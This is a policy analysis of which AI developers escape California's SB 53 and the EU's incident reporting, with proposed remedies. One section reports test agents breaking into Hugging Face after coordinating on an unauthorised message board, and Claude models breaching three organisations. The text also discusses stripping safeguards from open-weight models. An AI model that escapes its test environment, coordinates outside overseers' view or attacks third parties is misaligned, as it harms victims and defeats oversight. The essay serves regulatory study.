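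The TRI does worse because its reporting threshold depends on how much of a chemical a plant uses, while its data cover releases. In Snyder's Massachusetts data, the amount of a chemical a plant used, together with the type of chemical, the industry and the year, explained only about 7% of the variation in releases. The missing share also changed over time, and under her extreme assumption, missing releases rose from 5% of reported releases in 1991 to 57% in 1999.

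California and the EU measure size by training compute, and California also uses revenue. Nobody has shown how closely compute or revenue tracks the number or severity of incidents. AI has no equivalent of the Inventory, so no one can say whether the reports will cover 85% of the risk or 40%. That share can't stay stable if the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling.

Cut-off sampling is also meant for estimating totals. A foundry left out of a steel survey can't suddenly make more steel than the ten largest mills combined, but an AI model the law doesn't cover could in principle cause more harm in a day than all the incidents reported in the previous five years.

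### Whether the worst risk sits with a few covered companies

Many people who work on AI safety would object that the small companies hardly matter, because a handful of giant developers build the models that could cause a catastrophe and both laws cover all of those developers.

Pollution data give some support to the idea that the largest developers account for much of the risk. In 1999, 50 plants out of about 21,000 accounted for 31% of the releases reported to the US Toxics Release Inventory. In AI, the largest training runs tend to reach new capabilities first, and the big jump in hacking ability in April 2026 came from two closed American models. Developers that signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice had built about 70% of the largest models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list.

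A model can be at the frontier without meeting SB 53's definition of a frontier model. Bommasani and colleagues named eight noteworthy frontier models of March 2025, from Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Tencent and xAI. Epoch's estimates put only one of them, xAI's Grok-3, clearly above the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. So the panel that inspired SB 53 would apparently have counted several models as frontier models that the law's definition leaves out. Newer models from the biggest laboratories are larger, so the definition probably covers more of the frontier now.

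The objection is also about capability, and a weaker open-weight model that nobody can monitor may carry more risk than a stronger closed one.

The disagreement is about how much smaller the risk from a missing developer is. If each of eight covered developers has a 0.5% chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe, and each of 12 missing ones has a 0.1% chance, the missing developers account for 23% of the expected catastrophes. If their chance is 0.01% each, they account for 3%, and the objection is roughly correct.

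The risk from people who remove safeguards from open-weight models is even harder to estimate. 10a Labs counted 3,471 original models with safeguards removed on Hugging Face. If each had a one in 100,000 chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe, together they would add almost as much risk as the eight covered developers. At one in 10 million, they would add almost nothing. These chances are all invented, and no evidence available today could distinguish the two cases.

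There is some evidence from the chemical industry that small or obscure companies behave differently from large, well-known ones. According to a paper in EPA's 2004 proceedings, large plants have generally cut their toxic releases more successfully than small ones. A study of 1990 data cited in the paper found that subsidiaries of major corporations emitted significantly more of the chemicals they handled than other plants did, perhaps because the public pays less attention to them. A little-known AI start-up may similarly have less reason to spend money on safety, but it also usually has far fewer users, which tends to reduce the risk it poses.

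### What the 2026 break-ins show

The strongest support for the objection seems to be the news in July 2026 that models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems. These are two of the world's largest developers, but they also have the staff and records to find out what their models have done.

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers the attack on Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out. An August investigation by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

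The investigators could establish this only because somebody had kept the agents' messages. If a customer had run an open-weight model on rented computers and then deleted everything, the investigators would probably never have traced the attack to a model.

Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the break-ins happened in wrongly configured tests dating back to April. Anthropic puts a lot of effort into safety, yet around three months passed between the earliest tests and its disclosure. A company that didn't check its old test logs would not have known about the break-ins and so could not have disclosed them.

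Differences in detection alone could explain why a careful laboratory reports more incidents than a careless one. Suppose a careful laboratory has five incidents and discovers 80% of them, and a careless one has 20 and discovers 10%. The careful laboratory reports four incidents and the careless one reports two.

However, size surely matters to some extent. Few small companies could afford to run 1,200 agents at once, and the agents had to be good at hacking to do any damage. Victims also notice some attacks without the developer's help, as Hugging Face did. If small developers' agents were breaking into companies every week, somebody would probably have traced one of the attacks to them by now.

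How much we can infer from that silence depends on how likely break-ins are to be discovered. Suppose each of ten small developers had one break-in this year. If each break-in had a 50% chance of being traced and disclosed, the chance of hearing about none of them would be about one in 1,000, so the silence would be good evidence that they hadn't happened. If the chance was 10%, we would hear about none of them 35% of the time. The lower figure seems closer to the truth for developers who don't investigate themselves, because attribution in the Hugging Face case depended heavily on OpenAI's cooperation.

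These accidents happened while large laboratories were testing how well their models could hack. A developer that never runs such tests can't have an accident in one, so small developers may really have had fewer incidents of this kind. But a developer that doesn't test also releases its model without knowing how well the model can hack, and the risk won't show up as an incident until someone uses that ability.

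The break-ins are therefore solid evidence that the largest laboratories carry serious risk, and very weak evidence that the others don't.

These incidents may not appear in California's summary either. As far as is publicly known, they hurt nobody and caused nothing close to catastrophic damage, so SB 53 would cover them only if they counted as deception of the developer. The unauthorised message board might qualify. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's lawyers concluded that none of the incidents qualified, Cal OES could publish a count of zero for a year in which the industry's best-documented incidents involved two companies that the law fully covers. Ziosi and her co-authors expect such incidents to become more frequent and more consequential, which would make it more important to know what the count includes.

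### How the distortion differs from gap to gap

The formula applies most directly where incidents are missing. Some of the gaps remove other things, and mislead the reader in other ways.

| Gap | What the official record lacks | What a reader may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers below the revenue threshold (California) | Summaries of the risk from internal use | Most frontier developers assess their unreleased models |
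| Capable models below the compute thresholds (both) | Incident reports | AI is becoming safer |
| Non-signatories (EU) | Detail, and sometimes timeliness | Signatories have more failures |
| Derivatives of open-weight models (both) | Nearly all incidents | The danger comes mainly from accidents inside laboratories |

Frontier developers below the revenue threshold have to report incidents, so in principle the incident count includes them. But they are missing from forward-looking information, such as the summaries of in-house risk assessments that California receives. Suppose there are 15 frontier developers, ten large and five small. Nine of the large ones and one of the small ones assess the danger of using unreleased models in-house. From the summaries, California could conclude that 90% of frontier developers do this, when the true figure is 10 out of 15, or 67%. The 23-point gap is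 the small developers' share of all frontier developers (5/15) times the difference between the two groups' rates (90% − 20%). The mistake would be hard to notice, because a small developer with a dangerous unreleased model and no assessment produces no document.

Models below the compute thresholds distort the trend more than the level. Suppose there are 20 incidents this year, all involving models above the threshold, and 20 next year, eight of which involve new models that do the same work but fall below the threshold because they were trained with less compute. Reported incidents fall from 20 to 12, and a government could easily take credit for the 40% decline even though the total number of incidents hasn't changed. The same thing may have happened with the chemicals in Massachusetts.

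Non-signatories still send reports, so the count of incidents may be about right, but their reports may not contain the same information as signatories' reports. Suppose somebody got round a model's safeguards in each of ten incidents, six involving signatories and four involving non-signatories. All six signatories mention this because the code calls for it, but only one of the non-signatories does. If an analyst at the AI Office treats the three blanks as "no", safeguards will seem to have failed in every signatory's incident but in only a quarter of the others, and the companies that reported fully will look worse for it. Late reports similarly distort any count the office makes at a fixed date, because companies with firm deadlines will be overrepresented.

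The lack of reports about derivatives does the most to distort the mix of harms in the record. Suppose there are 30 serious incidents in a year. Ten are accidents inside large laboratories, and in the other 20 someone misused a modified open-weight model. The laboratories report their ten, but hardly anyone reports the other 20, so accidents make up almost all of the record but only a third of the incidents. A government that set its priorities from that record would spend most of its money on containing agents during tests and very little on preventing fraud or abuse images.

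## Ways to cover the missing developers

A government that wants a fuller picture can require more developers to report, learn about them from someone else, or publish an estimate of who is missing. California must reconsider each year who has to report, and since November 2026 it has had official recommendations for a stronger law. The EU needs new legislation less, because the Commission can already designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold.

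### The yearly review of California's definitions

The California Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The Carnegie Endowment presents this review as the law's way of addressing risky models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Its example is DeepSeek's 2025 models, which the law would not cover, although the US government's testing centre found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

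The California Department of Technology's instructions are narrower. As the department describes them, "frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, and "frontier developer" to developers "who are themselves at the frontier". GLM-5.3 trails the best closed models by six or seven months, so it isn't at the frontier in any ordinary sense, and someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model certainly isn't.

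The department could even read these instructions as a reason to raise the threshold. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, so a definition that kept pace with them would rise from 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 operations within a year, and developers between the two figures would no longer have to report. The department has more room to widen the definition of "large frontier developer". That term should apply to "well-resourced" developers, so it could cover companies that are rich but have few sales. The review is therefore better suited to correcting the revenue threshold than the compute threshold.

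It is also slow. The department stopped taking comments on 1 June 2026, before the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere came to light. A bill based on its first report would normally pass in autumn 2027 and take effect on 1 January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted for an earlier date. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a threshold that was right when comments closed would be almost six times too high by January 2028.

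Lawmakers could save time by letting an agency change the compute thresholds. The final version of SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the Government Operations Agency set them from 2027, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI. An earlier version of SB 53 gave the Attorney General a similar power, but lawmakers removed it.

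In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments to Newsom's expert panel, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) predicted that California's AI bills would not include a way to update their thresholds unless somebody championed it. They list three worries that stand in the way: companies can't plan around a moving threshold, an agency might extend the law far beyond its purpose, and the agency might lack the expertise to set the threshold well. Fixed review dates and required consultation would help with the first and third worries.

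For the second, they suggest a clause that limits updates to the most advanced models in at least one domain, or to models that materially increase a named risk. The second condition would be the useful one here, because it would let an agency cover a model like GLM-5.3 for its ability to build complete cyber exploits, even though better models exist.

### What the November 2026 recommendations would change

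On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom released recommendations that California's Government Operations Agency developed in consultation with Cal OES and four outside experts. Under these recommendations, the state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's life, expand incident reporting and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. It could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

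The standards promised in the announcement for "all AI developers" probably would not cover literally every developer, such as a shop that fine-tunes a model to answer questions about returns. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the recommendations deal only with catastrophic risk, and that the requirement to show a model can be shut down applies to developers of large systems.

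Most of the package would give the state more information about companies that already report. Developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, which would speed up reporting but not cover any more companies. A broader definition of an incident could cover the harmless escapes from test environments that SB 53 may miss now. But the number of reported incidents would then jump in the year the definition changed, even if the models had become no more dangerous, as reported lead releases did when the EPA cut its reporting threshold.

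Two of the recommendations would help cover the missing developers. One would extend whistleblower protection to former employees and contractors, including the outside testers a small lab may depend on.

Another option is to change who counts as a large frontier developer. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes third-party auditing of AI companies, agreed with the report that significant spending on AI research should be enough to qualify a company "regardless of their revenue", according to the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026). Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, also says the report calls for "fixing scoping in existing state laws".

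California could treat a frontier developer as large if, in the preceding year, it had more than $500 million in revenue or spent more than $500 million on AI research. The laboratory with $4 billion in the bank and no sales would then have to report its in-house risk assessments once it had spent that much in a year. So would a start-up whose revenue was about to jump from $60 million to $1.5 billion, because it would have spent the money on research before it made the sales. The change would not exempt any developer that reports now, because meeting either test would be enough.

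The cost of writing and maintaining a safety framework would be modest for companies of this size. Ten people at $300,000 each would cost $3 million, or 0.6% of a $500 million research budget.

Measuring research spending is harder. Under ordinary accounting, a company that buys $2 billion of chips and expects them to last five years records a cost of $400 million a year, so it could stay below the threshold in a year when it paid out four times the threshold. Computation also keeps getting cheaper. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that SB 1047's requirement of a $100 million training cost would for this reason in time have excluded models trained with far more than 10^26 operations. A spending test in SB 53 would also catch fewer companies each year unless the state lowered the figure.

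In January 2026, campaigners proposed a different version for the ballot. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), a new commission would have overseen companies that do substantial AI research in California and meet certain measures of scale. The initiative would not have covered a Chinese laboratory with no researchers in the state, whereas SB 53's definitions don't mention location.

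The rest of the November package could make the spending test harder to enact. A company that crosses the threshold today has to write a framework and send summaries. Under the recommendations it might also have to pay for independent evaluators, and a surcharge on their fees would fund CalCompute, the state's planned public computing service. Companies will lobby harder to keep the threshold high as the duties above it become more expensive, and in 2025 lawmakers raised it fivefold to address opposition. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring low-revenue laboratories only to send risk summaries, which cost little, and limiting the evaluator requirement to the largest companies.

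In their Carnegie report of 10 November, Ziosi and colleagues treat the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. They support "trust but verify", in which companies disclose their evidence about risk and the government checks it. Scope matters here because the state can't check a claim that no company has had to make. Their advice may reach the people who apply the law, since Michael Chen, one of the report's writers, now works at Cal OES.

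None of the November recommendations is law. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to work with them on "full incident reporting". AVERI would prefer that Newsom call a special session now. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI says the incident-reporting proposals are close to what he would have recommended, but that a lot depends on the details of the legislative text.

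Groups such as the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argue against widening the law. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the foundation says the two thresholds give SB 53 a clear scope, and the reporting provisions are meant to produce the information lawmakers need to refine the law. It accepts that the definition of a frontier model could be better. The argument for starting narrow is reasonable, but reports from covered companies can't show whether the companies left out should have been included.

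### Covering models by what they can do

A capability threshold would cover a model that reaches a certain level of performance, however little compute its developer used. This is the most direct way to cover models like DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The version of SB 1047 that California's Senate passed in May 2024 included a capability test. The bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. Under pressure from opponents who said the bill would stifle innovation, the Assembly replaced the capability test with the $100 million cost test.

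*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the two tests had opposite effects. The capability test was an alternative to the compute threshold, so it added models to the law, while the cost test was an extra condition, so it could only remove them. Three invented models illustrate the difference. A and C both took more than 10^26 operations to train, but C is weak. B is as strong as A but took only 9 × 10^24 operations.

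| Rule | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^26 | Covered | Missed | Covered |
| Compute above 10^26, or strong performance | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Compute above 10^26, and strong performance | Covered | Missed | Exempt |
| Compute above 10^24, and strong performance | Covered | Covered | Exempt |

Arnold and Bernardo recommend using compute as a first filter and then testing capabilities. This would help cover the missing developers only if lawmakers set the filter well below 10^26, as in the last row. At the present level, adding a capability test would shrink the law's coverage.

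A filter at 10^24 FLOP would mean testing many more models. Going by Epoch AI's counts, dozens or even hundreds had passed that level by mid-2025. The first round of tests could take little effort, though, because most of these models are clearly behind the best ones and a few public benchmarks would show it.

The wording of the test matters. Under SB 1047's version, developers would have had to compare their model with one trained on more than 10^26 operations in 2024. But the only model clearly above that figure on Epoch's list, Grok-3, came out in February 2025, so they would have been comparing their models with something nobody had released. A threshold based on named benchmarks would be clearer, but it would need frequent updating, and some developers tune their models for public benchmarks.

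Developers also can't know before training exactly how capable a model will be, and the Department of Technology has to prefer definitions that let a company know its status early. Compute is much better for this, since a developer can estimate it before training starts. One solution is for the capability test to trigger only incident reporting, which doesn't require a developer to prepare a framework in advance.

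Arnold and Bernardo suggest tiers of this kind, in which smaller companies would have to do some reporting but not the same evaluations. California could require incident reports from every developer above 10^24 operations, which would cost each company almost nothing in a year without incidents. SB 53 has no penalty that applies below its revenue threshold, so the Legislature would have to add one to make the duty work.

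The most useful idea for open-weight models comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. It defined a dual-use model as one that showed dangerous abilities or "could be easily modified" to show them, even if the model had safeguards meant to keep users from those abilities. Under a similar rule, a developer would have to assess its open-weight model in the form people will use after removing the refusals. The developer would then have to consider the risk from derivatives before releasing the weights, while it can still act on that risk. The order also set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than its general threshold.

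### Federal law has not displaced the state rules

As of late November 2026, Congress had not overridden the state laws on frontier AI. Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* describes several bipartisan bills that would require independent audits, incident reports and tests before release, but none has passed. The administration has preferred voluntary measures, including the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and an executive order can't by itself repeal a state statute.

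In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin reports hearing in Washington that Congress won't take up pre-emption in the rest of its current session. He thinks a court challenge is the bigger risk to California's plan. Wiblin hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and is campaigning for the recommendations, so he may be optimistic, but Tam's account of the bills is consistent with his.

A federal law could still narrow California's coverage without overriding the state's law. The Department of Technology must align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as SB 53's purposes allow. If Congress adopted a threshold of 10^27 operations, the department would have a legal reason to propose the same threshold, under which more developers would stop reporting.

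### Testing models without their developers' help

A government can download and test an open-weight model without its developer's permission, even if no law covers the developer. It can also remove the model's refusals first to measure what a malicious user would get. AISI and its American counterpart have tested the hacking abilities of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, whose developers have not signed the EU code and probably don't have to report to California.

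Testing can replace some of the information the government would have received in a developer's risk summary. It can't replace incident reports, because a test shows what a model could do, not what people have done with it. It also doesn't help with a low-revenue laboratory that keeps its best model in-house, because the government can't download that model.

The American testing centre is poorly equipped to do this work. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the centre, formerly CAISI and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Two former officials said the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

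If the centre still tests models but doesn't publish the results, the public knows less about Chinese open-weight models than it did in the summer. Cal OES might not see them either. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which is some evidence that the industry doesn't see this kind of testing as a threat.

California could pay for its own tests. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations that assess AI models for safety. The state could hire one of them to test each leading open-weight model within a few weeks of release. Rif Saurous, who works at the testing organisation METR, told the state Senate that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories that let them in. A tester hired by the state would avoid this problem because it could download the model and wouldn't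 need the developer's goodwill.

### Reports from hosts, cloud companies and victims

Other people often see part of an incident that the developer misses, and American law already requires reports from such people in other fields. Hospitals, for example, have to tell the Food and Drug Administration when a medical device may have caused a patient's death, so the manufacturer isn't the only source. For AI, similar reports could come from the sites that host models, the companies that rent out computers, and the victims.

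**Hosting sites** know which models are popular, which are advertised as having their safeguards removed, and which they have taken down. Hugging Face has about 3 million public models, so requiring sites to inspect every model would be very expensive and would mostly turn up harmless ones. Requiring them to report each model they remove for safety reasons would be much less work. Under that rule, the authorities would have learned about the account with 936 compressed copies of models with their safeguards removed, if Hugging Face took it down. The reports would contain little information about harm, though, because hosting sites don't see what people do with the files.

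**Cloud companies** can see how much computing a customer rents. Suppose a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training. The time needed is then the number of operations divided by that speed:

| Job | Operations | Chip-hours | Roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run at the EU's threshold | 10^25 | 6.9 million | 9,600 chips for a month |
| Large fine-tune | 10^22 | 6,900 | 10 chips for a month |
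| Attempt to remove refusals | 2.7 × 10^18 | 1.9 | One chip for an afternoon |

A cloud company could easily notice the first job and report it, which would help a government learn who is training large models. The 2023 executive order similarly told the Commerce Department to set reporting conditions for large computing clusters as well as for models. The last job would not stand out among millions of ordinary ones. To find it, the company would have to inspect its customers' data, and most customers would reasonably object.

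**Victims and the public** can already report to Cal OES, but SB 53 only states that the office "may" review their reports. If it doesn't read a hospital's report of an attack, the attack won't be in the annual summary. Changing "may" to "must" would be a one-word amendment, but Cal OES would need staff to filter out reports that are mistaken or unrelated to catastrophic risk.

Victims usually can't say which model was involved. A form that asked for what they do know (the date, the kind of attack, copies of messages or code) would still be useful, because investigators could compare reports. If several hospitals received nearly identical exploit code in the same week, for example, one modified model might have produced all of it.

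### Publishing the gap with the figures

Cal OES could also publish a short statement of coverage with each annual summary. It wouldn't bring in any new reports, but it would stop readers from drawing some of the wrong conclusions described in the previous section. For the invented industry of 20 developers, in which two start-ups cross the threshold in the second year, the statement might look like this:

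| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported | 24 | 26 |
| Developers with a duty to report | 8 | 10 |
| Incidents at developers covered in both years | 24 | 24 |
| Estimated developers outside the law | 12 | 10 |

The third row is the most useful because it compares the same eight developers in both years. It shows no change, so readers would not mistake the 8% rise in incidents or the 13% fall in the average for a real change.

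Cal OES doesn't have all of these figures. SB 53 doesn't make frontier developers register, so the state may not know about a company that has trained a model above 10^26 operations and kept it in-house. Requiring a one-page notice when a developer crosses the threshold would fix this at almost no cost. The EU already requires providers to notify the Commission when a model enters the systemic-risk class. Developers that stop being covered could also report why, as Massachusetts asks its factories to do. This would distinguish a company whose sales have fallen from one that has learned to train an equally capable model with less compute.

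The number of developers outside the law can only be estimated, and the estimate should be a range. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, may be above or below the EU's threshold, so its developer should be counted as uncertain. The Department of Technology has to study which developers are covered for its own yearly report, which is due on the same day as the Cal OES summary, so the two agencies could share the work.

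Estimating how many incidents are missing is harder, but possible with a second source. Suppose developers report 24 incidents, and Cal OES confirms ten from public reports, four of which the developers also reported. If the public is equally likely to notice any incident, the developers reported about 40% of all incidents, so the total is about 24 ÷ 0.4 = 60. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

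The assumption probably fails for AI in a predictable direction, because people are more likely to recognise the involvement of a famous model than of a fine-tune with 40 downloads. If six of the ten publicly reported incidents were on the developers' list, the estimate would be 24 ÷ 0.6 = 40, although the true total was still 60. Cal OES could therefore present such an estimate as a likely minimum. The estimate would also be very rough with numbers this small, since one more or one fewer match changes it a lot.

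A statement of coverage could reveal which company had an incident, although SB 53 requires the summary to be anonymous. If only one start-up crosses the threshold in a year and the newcomers' incidents rise from zero to one, readers will know whose incident it was. Cal OES could leave out any row with fewer than, say, three companies.

The EU has no public summary to attach a statement to, but the AI Office could publish how many incident reports it receives from signatories and non-signatories of the code, along with the number of providers in each group. Readers could then at least see if non-signatories had filed no reports.

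### What still works after a model has been downloaded

Most of these remedies apply to companies, but a model that thousands of people have downloaded no longer depends on the company that made it.

| Remedy | Does it reach copies people already have? |
|---|---|
| Spending test for large frontier developers | No |
| Lower compute threshold or capability test | No, though the original developer may have to report incidents it hears about |
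| State shutdown order | Only for versions that a company runs for customers |
| Government testing | Yes for what the model can do, no for who uses it |
| Reports from hosting sites | Only for copies on the site |
| Reports from cloud companies | Only for large jobs on rented computers |
| Reports from victims and the public | Yes, if someone notices the harm |
| Statement of coverage | No, but readers learn that these incidents are missing |

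Under the shutdown recommendation, developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency, CalMatters reports. The developer of an open-weight model can turn off its own service but not the copies on other people's computers, so a strict version of this rule would effectively ban releasing the weights of large models. The more careful July 2025 draft of SB 53 asked developers only to disclose whether they could shut down a model "under their control", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The Legislature's choice of wording in 2027 could matter more to open-weight developers than anything it does about thresholds.

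The time to act on a dangerous open-weight model is therefore before its release, when the developer can still remove dangerous material from the training text or withhold the weights. Testing at that stage doesn't guarantee that the developer will do either, since Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights after the joint British and American tests.
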